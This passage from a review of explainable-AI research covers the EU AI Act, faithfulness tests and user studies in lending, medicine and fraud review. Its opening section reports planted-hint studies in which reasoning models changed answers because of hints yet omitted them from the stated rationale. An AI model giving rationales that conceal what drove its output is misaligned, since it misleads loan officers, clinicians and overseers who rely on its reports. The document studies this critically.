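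Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39% (cited in Young, 2026). Young's *Lie to Me* repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and how a model was trained predicted it better than the model's size did. On average, models mentioned a hint least often (35.5%) when it appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

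Models like these write out a long working text before they answer, and many users see only the answer. Young used a keyword search and found that about 87.5% of the working texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, only the working text mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither text did, so the answer mentioned it in about a third of cases.

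If a bank asked a language model to assess loan files, the model might follow a manager's note in a file recommending refusal but write a rationale about job history. The loan officer would have no reason to doubt the rationale, especially if the applicant's job history really was short.

These percentages are rough. Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The questions were exam questions, the hints were artificial, and newer models may behave differently. The test also detects only one kind of unfaithfulness, since a rationale can mention the hint and be wrong about everything else. Baker and colleagues have argued that incomplete reasoning can still help people monitor a model for misbehaviour, but a loan officer who needs the actual reason for one decision needs a more faithful explanation.

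### Scoring methods against the AI Act

In April 2026, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul's *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* came close to giving providers a list of methods that satisfy the law. The researchers chose ten methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys and scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. ChatGPT drafted the scores from their instructions, and the researchers then checked the drafts against the literature and revised all of them.

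Next, they read the Act to decide which properties each article calls for, and weighted mandatory properties at 1, preferable ones at 0.75 and partly required ones at 0.5. To score a method for an article, they took the weighted average of its property scores within each group, then averaged the groups that the article requires. Under Articles 13 and 14, SHAP scored 0.88 for faithfulness and 0.80 for robustness, for an average of 0.84. It also came first for Article 11, on technical documentation, and for Article 86, on reasons for individual decisions.

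Sovrano and colleagues state that the scores do not prove legal compliance, and there are several reasons to agree. They did not run any method on a real system, so the scores summarise opinions about published research. The scores only compare the ten methods, so even the best might be inadequate. Article 13 does not explicitly require explanations to be faithful or robust, so the weights rest on the researchers' interpretation, which no court has tested. The ranking held when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the 1-to-5 scores in the same way.

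One of those scores, SHAP's 5 out of 5 for not leaving out features that matter, is also doubtful. In the loan example, exact Shapley values gave job history a value of zero when the reference applicant also had a short one, although a longer job history would have reversed the refusal. The score may be fair for a well-chosen reference, but whether a provider complies depends on its particular system, including the reference it uses.

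### What a faithfulness requirement can ask for

NIST and *FUTURE-AI* call in general terms for explanations to be correct. A guideline could instead call for specific statements that a provider can make and an auditor with access to the model can check.

For attributions, the provider would name the method and the reference, report how it measured faithfulness and what it found, and state how much the attributions change when it retrains the model to perform equally well. The bank's explanation might then read: "Compared with an applicant who has no missed payments and a long job history, you lost 25 points for missed payments and 15 for a short job history." If the provider also ran the model on changed inputs, it could add that a longer job history alone would raise the score to 60.

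A provider that gives a counterfactual explanation should state the conditions under which its advice holds. In Günther and colleagues' example, a 32-year-old is told that she needs $10,000 more in her account. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reapplies, and the model may treat a 34-year-old differently. They propose an "explanation card", on which the provider lists the changes that would leave the advice valid and those that might not. Their sample card, based on German credit data, includes advice to save 100 marks, a warning not to open a checking account in the meantime, and a note that changing jobs may also alter the result. The bank would have to add that the advice no longer applies if it replaces the model.

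A SHAP card meant for doctors shows how the model's output changes as a feature changes, next to the attributions. In one example, the attributions for age rise among similar patients, so a doctor would probably infer that the model predicts higher risk for older patients. But for the patient in question, the predicted risk falls with age. The card also has a band for the possible change in the output, and a very wide band warns the doctor not to draw conclusions from the attributions.

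Providers of saliency maps could report a scrambling check and a test of whether covering the highlighted area changes the output. They should not offer the maps as error warnings without evidence from hospitals like the one that will use them. On the current evidence, the model's confidence is a better warning. For written rationales, providers could publish the results of planted-hint tests on realistic files, including how often the visible answer mentioned the hint. Without such results, they should label the rationale as an argument for the output and not claim that it records how the model reached that output.

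These measures do not guarantee that a complicated model can be explained. A provider that runs the checks will sometimes find that its attributions give no reliable information about how the model behaves near a particular case. A faithfulness requirement should then oblige the provider to withhold those attributions or mark them as unreliable.

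## How people read explanations

Suppose the bank's attributions are accurate, it has disclosed the reference applicant, and it shows the loan officer both next to the score of 40. If the refusal is wrong, the explanation helps only if she looks at it, understands it and changes her decision because of it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same sequence for doctors, in which a doctor receives bad advice with an explanation, notices something wrong with the explanation, and rejects the advice. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence separately, and at each step some people fail.

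### Whether people look

Nagendran and colleagues had 19 intensive-care physicians each treat six simulated patients with sepsis in a simulation suite while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The physicians prescribed fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation on a large screen and could change their doses. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous, with extreme over- or underdoses. Each recommendation came with four explanations: the most important inputs, the most influential past cases, the predicted effect of a dose change on mortality, and a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives.

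The physicians made an average of 962 eye fixations per case on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations in the unsafe cases and 75 in the safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians still resisted the dangerous noradrenaline doses, and their final prescriptions were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones. They seem to have recognized the danger from their own knowledge of the patient and the drug.

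A serious limitation of Nagendran and colleagues' study is that each patient's explanations were identical in the safe and unsafe versions, so they could not have revealed that a dose was unsafe. The study therefore shows where physicians looked when a dose alarmed them, but not whether they would have caught a faulty reason. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest increase in attention to the explanations, and no physician worked without them.

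The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings had no relation to how much they had looked at each one. They rated past cases lowest, at 1.4, even though they looked at them more than at any other explanation after accounting for the space each took up. Past cases were mostly text, which takes longer to read.

Disagreement attracts attention in other settings too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists who diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas, participants made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI or the lesion was complex. The paper interprets the extra fixations as a sign of mental effort, but participants could have been examining the lesion as much as the AI's reasons.

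People may hardly read an AI's explanation when the AI agrees with them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed 283 people recruited online to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first prediction from a table of grades, debts and family background, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final prediction. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw which features had influenced the suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. Participants spent about half as long on the final prediction when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

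In one case, the researchers hid an instruction inside the explanation that told participants to pick the wrong answer. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. That figure probably exaggerates how little people read in general. The case was the easiest in the set and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. A few may also have read the instruction and ignored it. People who took under two seconds over the final choice were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% of those who took more than 20 seconds, so the quick participants were not careless. They skimmed when the answer looked obvious, which is sensible unless both they and the AI are wrong.

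The form of the explanation also matters. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues asked 92 radiologists to grade both breasts in 15 mammography examinations. The AI suggestions were deliberately wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. One group had no explanation, another could open a heatmap, and the rest could also open a bar chart showing how much features such as density, shape and the patient's age had contributed. The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where it was available, but looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9%.

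Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that experts prefer explanations similar to what they already work with, which for radiologists is images. The interface could also explain the preference, because the heatmap took one click, while the bar chart appeared only when the radiologist hovered the mouse over a specific spot, and closed after ten seconds. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand and made up the scores in the bar charts, so the experiment shows which explanations radiologists open, but not how they would use a real model's output. Opening the heatmap did not protect them from the AI's errors, since their own errors followed the AI's about equally in all three groups.

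People who already trust an AI may be the most likely to read its explanations. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that participants who trusted the AI more also used its explanations more, while those who trusted it less tended to go to the underlying evidence. One sceptic said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation between trust and use of explanations was weak (0.26), and its direction is unclear, since reading an explanation may itself create trust. If the same pattern holds in a bank, officers who distrust the AI would tend to check the credit file, while those who trust it would tend to read the attributions.

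### What people take an explanation to mean

Researchers often measure understanding by asking people to predict a model's output on new cases, presuming that people who can do this have learned something about the model. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, used this task to study how people reason from attributions. They asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud, then tested 335 people online. Participants used five features to predict which of two labels a model would give to a wine, a patch of forest or a person's income.

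Some participants saw signed attributions, whose bars pointed towards one label or the other. These students all settled on adding up the bars by eye and choosing the label with the larger total. Other participants saw only how strongly each feature supported the model's answer, without being told the answer, and their methods varied. Some remembered which way each feature had pushed in earlier cases and then added up the bars. Others looked for earlier cases with similar values on the most important features. A few ignored the values and learned patterns in the bars alone. For example, one student decided that a wine was "type 1" whenever vinegar taint mattered more than alcohol.

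The last method fails because a feature can be important whether it counts for or against an applicant. In the bank's case, payment history could get the same long bar for an applicant with several missed payments and for one with none. An officer who had learned that a long bar there means "refuse" would wrongly refuse the second applicant.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimated how common each method was online by fitting a computer simulation of each one to participants' answers. Among people who saw the unsigned bars, only 3–7% of sessions matched the method that ignored the values, while 22–35% matched a method that ignored the explanation altogether. People who saw signed attributions generally predicted the model better than people who saw no explanation.

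This benefit is real but narrow. The method guarantees that adding the bars to the reference score gives the model's score. The loan officer would only arrive at the applicant's 40, which was already on her screen. She could do this perfectly for every applicant without knowing which refusals were mistakes. Bin Rawshan and colleagues treat the ability to predict a model as a precondition for working well with it. Their participants were lay people with only five features to consider.

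*Rules or Weights?* (2026), by the same team, compares two ways of summarising a whole model. After a think-aloud study with 24 students, 340 people online learned about a neural network that used six features to grade wines or sort mushrooms. Some saw weights, the numbers that each feature is multiplied by before the results are added up. Others saw rules as a small decision tree, and a third group saw a mixture of the two. Participants had to predict the network's output and, in a separate task, change one feature to change the output.

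Neither rules nor weights worked better in every test. With the explanation in view, people predicted the mushroom model correctly 78.7% of the time from decision-tree rules and 65.6% from weights, where guessing would give 50%. For wine, weights did better once the explanation was hidden, by 72.3% to 63.9%. The researchers point out that the mushroom data contain more abrupt, non-linear relationships, which a tree can express but a weighted sum can't. Rules were also harder to remember. People who had learned the mushroom rules fell to 63.9% without the tree in front of them, while the weights group's accuracy did not drop significantly. A loan officer who consults a decision tree once and then works from memory may therefore apply the wrong thresholds.

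Participants found it much harder to work out what would change the output. On the wine data, they succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with weights and 26.8% with rules. Some of them repeated the last change they had tried, according to the team's simulation. The failures were also partly due to the explanation, a simplified copy of the network that matched it in 90% of cases but had slightly different thresholds. A participant could move a value just past a threshold in the tree, as the tree suggested, without changing the network's answer.

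Most attempts on the wine data failed, even though the researchers had already excluded 300 people, nearly half of everyone they recruited, for failing simple questions about the display. This is a good reason to compute counterfactuals for people.

### Ratings and understanding among HR managers

Professionals can like an explanation even when it makes them understand less. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested 410 human-resources managers in Germany on a dashboard modelled on a commercial tool that ranks job applicants. Each manager first judged the plain dashboard, then a version that added one explanation, either a list of the important features, a counterfactual headed "What if?", or a summary of the criteria the model used.

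Managers rated how trustworthy, clear and useful each dashboard seemed. They also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about it, including one that the second-placed candidate had more suitable skills. Kalff and Simbeck then grouped the managers by their self-rated AI literacy.

| Explanation added | Rating, all managers | Correct answers, low literacy | Correct answers, medium literacy | Correct answers, high literacy |
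|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 3.10 → 3.31* | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactual | 2.81 → 3.10* | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Model criteria | 2.85 → 3.11* | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

*Each cell gives the average before and after the explanation was added. Correct answers are out of five. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.*

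Ratings rose with all three explanations, but the rise was significant only among managers with medium or high literacy. Understanding improved significantly in one of the nine comparisons and fell significantly in four. The summary of the model's criteria lowered understanding scores in every group. Random guessing among the three answers would give 1.67 correct on average, so most of these managers were not far above chance.

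Part of the single gain may reflect a starting score that was low by chance. Highly literate managers who saw the important features went from 1.98 on the plain dashboard to 3.35, but comparable managers in the other two groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 on it. Everyone also saw the plain version first, and no group saw it twice, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the changes in either direction. Managers rated their own literacy, and those who rated it highest had the lowest average understanding on the plain dashboard in all three groups, which suggests overconfidence.

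### Whether an explanation changes the reader's mind

An explanation can persuade people who read it, even of a wrong answer. In Spillner and colleagues' student drop-out task, participants switched to the AI's answer 42.9% of the time when it disagreed with their first choice. Compared with no explanation, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5, and a bar chart multiplied them by about 4.9. Highlighting had no clear effect, although all three formats gave the same kind of information.

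Text was most persuasive for participants with no experience of AI. They switched in 77% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right, so the text barely helped them tell good advice from bad. Participants with AI experience did somewhat better with text, switching in 51% and 37% of these cases, respectively.

These figures come from an unplanned analysis with no experts among the participants, and the estimates are very uncertain (the one for text ranges from about 2 to 22 times the odds). The researchers tested highlighting and no explanation in one round, with scripted suggestions, and text and bar charts in a later round, with a real model. Some of the difference between formats may therefore come from the AI.

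An explanation can also satisfy people without giving them any information. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people accepted empty excuses for small inconveniences. Shymanski, Brue and Sen applied it to AI in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the best age after each, and then did ten more without help.

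After each practice case, one group also read a real reason, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group read a contentless explanation, which said only that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most. A third group got no explanation. A bank could easily write a contentless explanation: "Your score reflects your payment record, your job history and how they work together."

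In the test, people who had read real reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for people who had read contentless reasons and 2.87 for people given no explanations. The difference between real and contentless reasons was significant. But those two groups were equally satisfied with the AI assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

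Contentless explanations, however, left participants no more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did. Shymanski and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, by Eiband and colleagues, contentless explanations raised trust in a system for recommending healthy choices as much as real ones did. In another, by Nourani and colleagues, confidence differed significantly between people who saw meaningful heatmaps and people who saw meaningless ones. The Social Security task was a form of tutoring in which the AI was always right, so it can't show whether a contentless explanation would make a loan officer accept a bad score.

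Explanations seem to persuade people most when they are unsure of the answer and so least able to check it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged a language model's answers and rated how familiar they were with each problem. Those who knew the answer could check the model themselves. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time seemed most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short explanation. This is only one study, and it relies on participants' own ratings of what they knew.

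### Reasons that match what experts already think

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted an AI slightly more when the features in its explanation overlapped with the ones they had picked out in the image themselves. Across 871 images on which the dermatologist and the AI agreed about the diagnosis, the correlation between trust and overlap was only 0.087. It disappeared when the same doctors saw the AI's diagnoses without explanations, so the explanations probably did cause it. But an effect this small would hardly matter in a clinic. The analysis also left out every image on which the dermatologist and the AI disagreed, so it can't show whether reasons like their own make doctors accept a wrong diagnosis.

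Unfamiliar reasons can have a larger effect. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments, and 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, they chose between making the prediction themselves and handing it to an AI whose answer they could not see. A random half first saw charts of how each feature affected the AI's predictions in general.

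The estate agents were overconfident. Without the charts, they expected to price 54% of apartments correctly (within 10% of the listing price) but managed 11%. With the charts, they expected 44% and managed 14%, though the change in actual success could be due to chance. The charts lowered the agents' confidence in themselves, which led them to delegate more often and with better results. Across the two experiments, this happened mainly when the charts showed that the AI's logic differed from the expert's. The agents' beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not change significantly.

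An expert who sees an unfamiliar reason in an explanation may doubt her own judgment rather than the model. That was useful here because the estate agents had good reason to be less confident. A loan officer might react the same way to a model that relies on a false pattern, and the paper acknowledges that explaining such a model could lower experts' justified confidence in their own judgment. The participants made only a few predictions each and got no feedback until the end, so the study can't show how long the drop in confidence lasts.

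### Recurring misreadings

Several mistakes come up repeatedly in this research and in the warnings that accompany it, though the evidence for them is uneven.

- **Taking satisfaction for understanding** is the best-documented mistake. The HR managers liked dashboards that they understood less well, the Social Security participants were as happy with empty reasons as with real ones, and the physicians' ratings of usefulness did not match what they looked at. These are different people doing different tasks. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations raised trust in most of the studies it covered, which is therefore weak evidence that clinicians understood them.
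- **Taking the presence of an explanation for competence** has mixed support. Text persuaded inexperienced participants almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which explained advice had more influence whether the explanation was good or poor. Against this, contentless explanations in the Social Security study did no better than none.
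- **Taking agreement for correctness** rests mostly on one study, the drop-out experiment, which measured how much less time people spend when the AI agrees with them. It did not ask them why. The risk is easy to see in lending, because an officer and a model that both rely on a file containing a namesake's missed payments will agree and both be wrong.
- **Reading the size of a bar as the value of the feature** also rests on one study, *CoAX*, and was rare there.
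- **Taking importance for cause** is the mistake that experts warn about most and that these experiments test least. None of them asked participants whether a feature causes the outcome in the world. An officer who sees 15 points lost to a short job history might conclude that keeping a job makes people repay, when the attribution only describes the model. It is plausible that people read attributions this way, but the studies above don't show how many do.

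### Fitting an explanation to its reader

The first of the eight recurring recommendations is to fit the explanation to its reader. This evidence suggests that readers' preferences are a poor guide to doing so, though designers often rely on them. A bank would learn more by asking its loan officers questions with right answers, such as whether a longer job history alone would get an applicant approved, or which of three scores rests on a mistake in the file. The researchers who tested the HR managers found, with only five such questions, that an explanation their participants liked was confusing them.

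The bank should also choose the form of an explanation based on what the reader has to do. An officer who needs to see what pulled a score down should get a bar chart that shows whether each factor raised or lowered it. An officer who has to tell an applicant how to get approved should get a counterfactual that the bank has run through the model, since people are bad at working one out themselves. A rule that an officer must apply from memory needs to be very short. None of these comparisons establishes whether such choices lead to better decisions.

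Warnings should appear on the screen separately from the explanation. If officers skim the explanation whenever they agree with the score, they may miss a note there that the applicant's file is unusual. In the apartment-pricing experiments, an explicit warning helped.

Sorting readers by how well they say they understand AI looks risky, given how the most confident HR managers did on the plain dashboard. Testing every reader would be safer, but many may fail. About a third of the people recruited for *CoAX* failed the screening questions about its display, as did nearly half of those recruited for the comparison of rules and weights. Researchers can exclude people who fail, but a bank still has to send them a decision.

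## Whether explanations improve decisions

Testing whether people understand explanations can't show whether explanations are worth requiring. A loan officer can understand an explanation perfectly and decide no better, or misread it and still decide better, for instance because the words "missed payments" send her back to the credit file. Researchers therefore have to count right and wrong decisions, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they compare.

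### What to compare an explained AI with

Suppose a bank tries four arrangements on old loan applications for which it knows who repaid. The figures are invented.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 70% |
| Officers who see the model's score | 78% |
| Officers who see the score and its attributions | 79% |
| The model alone | 82% |

Officers who see the AI's score with an explanation do 9 points better than officers with no help, but 8 of those points come from the score and only 1 from the explanation. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 9-point gain. The bank can only discover how much the explanation adds by comparing these officers with others who see only the score. The model alone also does better than officers who have the explanation, so their overrides do more harm than good. The bank therefore has no human-AI synergy, which researchers define as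 a person and an AI together doing better than either would alone.

Published studies sometimes compare an explained model only with no model at all. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which five anaesthesiologists looked for signs that a patient's blood oxygen would drop during surgery. They did better with an explained model than with no model. Nobody tested them with the prediction alone, so the result is good evidence for the model but doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

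### The pooled estimates

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all about sorting cases into categories. Because the tasks differed, Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two groups' averages in units of the standard deviation. The intervals below give the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

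| Comparison | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

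If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.52 means that the average person given AI with explanations does better than about 70% of people with no help. An SMD of 0.09 means that the same person does better than about 54% of people given AI without explanations, where 50% would mean no difference.

Even the overall estimate of 0.09 may be too high. A study has a high risk of bias if, for example, the researchers assigned people to groups in an unclear way or dropped participants afterwards. The estimated benefit of explanations was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. Without the highest-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Haag's ratings were also fairly lenient, since a study could count as low-risk even if the researchers hadn't published their analysis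 plan in advance.

However, when Haag removed five unusual results instead, the estimate was 0.10, its interval stayed above zero, and the remaining studies agreed closely. The average benefit is therefore probably small and positive, though it could be zero. About half of the variation between the results came from real differences between studies rather than chance, so explanations may help a lot in some settings and do harm in others.

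The results do not justify ranking the types of explanation, so they are not grounds for preferring attributions to counterfactuals in a guideline. Only attributions had a statistically significant benefit, but the intervals for the other two types were wide and overlapped with theirs, and the differences between types were not significant. The analysis also provides little evidence about interpretable models, because most of the studies used explanations produced after the fact.

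Haag did not compare people who had explained AI with the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone did so for human-AI teams in general in a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the person and the AI by 0.23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since automated the work in *AutoAnalysis*, where AI agents search for studies, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all new and all about generative AI. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35.

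The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also test the AI by itself. The researchers checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. Still, the same pattern appeared in both analyses, which used almost entirely different studies, so a hospital or bank should not assume that a person reviewing an AI's output will do better than the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002), but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. The gain is relative to people with no AI at all, so it includes the benefit of the AI's answer. The analysis also compares different experiments with one another, not people randomly assigned to see or not see an explanation within one experiment. If the experiments with explanations tended to use stronger models, people in them would have gained more even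 if the explanations didn't help. The size of the gain also varied with other features of the experiments, including the type of participant, with crowdworkers benefiting less than other people. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and say that they do not establish causes.

### Clinicians and medical images

Doctors might use explanations better than the average participant in an experiment because they can recognize a sensible reason. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image-reading AI. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement. This looks much better than Haag's result, but the count combines studies that compared explained AI with AI-only support and studies that compared it with no AI. Most of the studies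 were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

One of those eight made both comparisons. Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. When the map led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong. Comparing only the first and last arrangements would have shown a 6-point gain from explained AI, though most of it came from the prediction.

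In another of the stronger studies, 28 clinicians assessed possible breast cancers with increasingly detailed AI explanations. The more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest version of the AI. Ud Din and colleagues report that 45 physicians in an emergency department did not change their diagnoses when using AI with heatmaps to read chest X-rays for COVID-19, although the model was accurate. However, a real-world study of narrowed neck arteries at three centres found a significant improvement in diagnosis.

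The reviewers think explanations that show similar cases, or evidence for and against a diagnosis, are more promising than heatmaps because they make doctors compare alternatives. In one study, showing similar cases was associated with a rise in accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians relied on the AI more sensibly when they saw contrasting arguments. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. The best-designed study in the group tested counterfactual images on 118 people who were not medical experts, and its main results were about understanding, trust and satisfaction. Haag's interval for example-based explanations ranges from a small harm to a moderate benefit.

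### When the model is biased

Guidelines often present explanations as a safeguard against a faulty model, so the most relevant test uses a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran such a test with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

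Each clinician first judged two patients without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned clinicians to see an AI's predictions with or without image-based explanations. A standard model made the predictions for three patients, and a model the researchers had deliberately biased made them for three others.

| AI shown | Change from the clinicians' 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
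| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, a gain that was not statistically significant. The interval for this gain runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so explanations may have helped somewhat, but the data rule out anything close to a full recovery.

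The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This makes the result more telling than that of the eye-tracking study of intensive-care physicians, in which the explanations could not have exposed the dangerous advice. Clinicians may have missed the bias because a heatmap shows only which areas of an image influenced a model, so a bright patch over a bone does not reveal that the model was using bone density.

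### When the advice is always right

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the clearer gains from explanations. In the study, 222 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that experts had checked and found correct. Some of the X-rays had marks showing where the problem was. The marks improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians, who don't specialize in reading X-rays, by 5.66% (p = 0.042). Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which could be due to chance, although they too seemed to benefit on the hardest case.

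Pointing to the right place on an image plausibly helps someone who doesn't read X-rays all day. But all the advice in this experiment was correct, so a physician who simply copied it would have scored 100%. We therefore can't tell from the gain whether the explanations helped physicians see the disease or just made them more likely to follow the advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same problem, and acknowledges that it tested only correct advice and that errors could change the result.

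A hospital could use Gaube and colleagues' finding to decide how to display AI advice it already has good reason to trust, but the finding is not evidence that marked X-rays will help emergency physicians notice when the AI is wrong.

### A fraud test made realistic

Two studies of the same three fraud analysts at an online retailer illustrate how much the design of a test matters. The retailer's model gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The company automatically approves low-scoring orders and declines high-scoring ones, and the analysts review those in between. In the first study, from 2021, Jesus and colleagues found that explanations significantly improved the analysts' accuracy.

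Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the first test was too unlike the job. Half of its orders were fraudulent, so they restored the actual rate of 15%. They also let analysts pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work, and raised the number of orders in each arrangement to 500. As placebos, they added explanations that listed randomly chosen features and explanations that listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

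The researchers also changed the measure of success. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but the retailer loses far more by approving a fraudulent order than by blocking an honest one, so they calculated the share of possible revenue lost to the analysts' mistakes. With the values they chose, approving a fraudulent $100 order counts as a loss of $300, which covers the refund, the lost goods and the encouragement to other fraudsters. Blocking an honest $100 order counts as a loss of $80, since many customers will pay another way. An honest $100 order that goes through is worth $400, including the customer's future purchases.

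Suppose an analyst reviews ten $100 orders, nine honest and one fraudulent. Each honest order represents $400 in possible revenue, for a total of $3,600. If she makes one mistake, her accuracy is 90% whichever order she gets wrong. But approving the fraudulent order loses $300, or 8.3% of the possible revenue, while blocking an honest one loses $80, or 2.2%.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per order |
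|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51 |
| … with SHAP attributions | 9.7% | 67 |
| … with TreeInterpreter attributions | 10.0% | 66 |
| … with LIME attributions | 11.6% | 58 |
| … with random features | 9.0% | 56 |
| … with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 |

The score made analysts much faster. None of the three explanation methods significantly reduced the revenue lost, and two of them, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, slowed analysts by about 15 seconds per order. The real explanations did no better than the placebos. Even so, analysts said "I'm sure" over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone.

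The new measure cannot fully explain the reversal, because explanations didn't improve ordinary accuracy this time either. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear which one mattered. The study also had only three analysts, who saw the arrangements in a fixed order with the placebos last, by which time they may have learned to ignore unhelpful lists. In interviews, the analysts said they normally get feedback on their decisions, which the experiment did not provide. But these were all the analysts available for the job, and they worked on real orders. For a bank with a similar review queue, this study is better evidence than a larger one with online volunteers.

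### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from mazes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who follow wrong advice are often making a sensible choice about effort. A person can rely on the AI at almost no cost, or she can engage with the task, by doing it herself or by checking the answer. She will check if the likely benefit is worth the trouble. In a simplified form, she checks when

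$$p \times b > c$$

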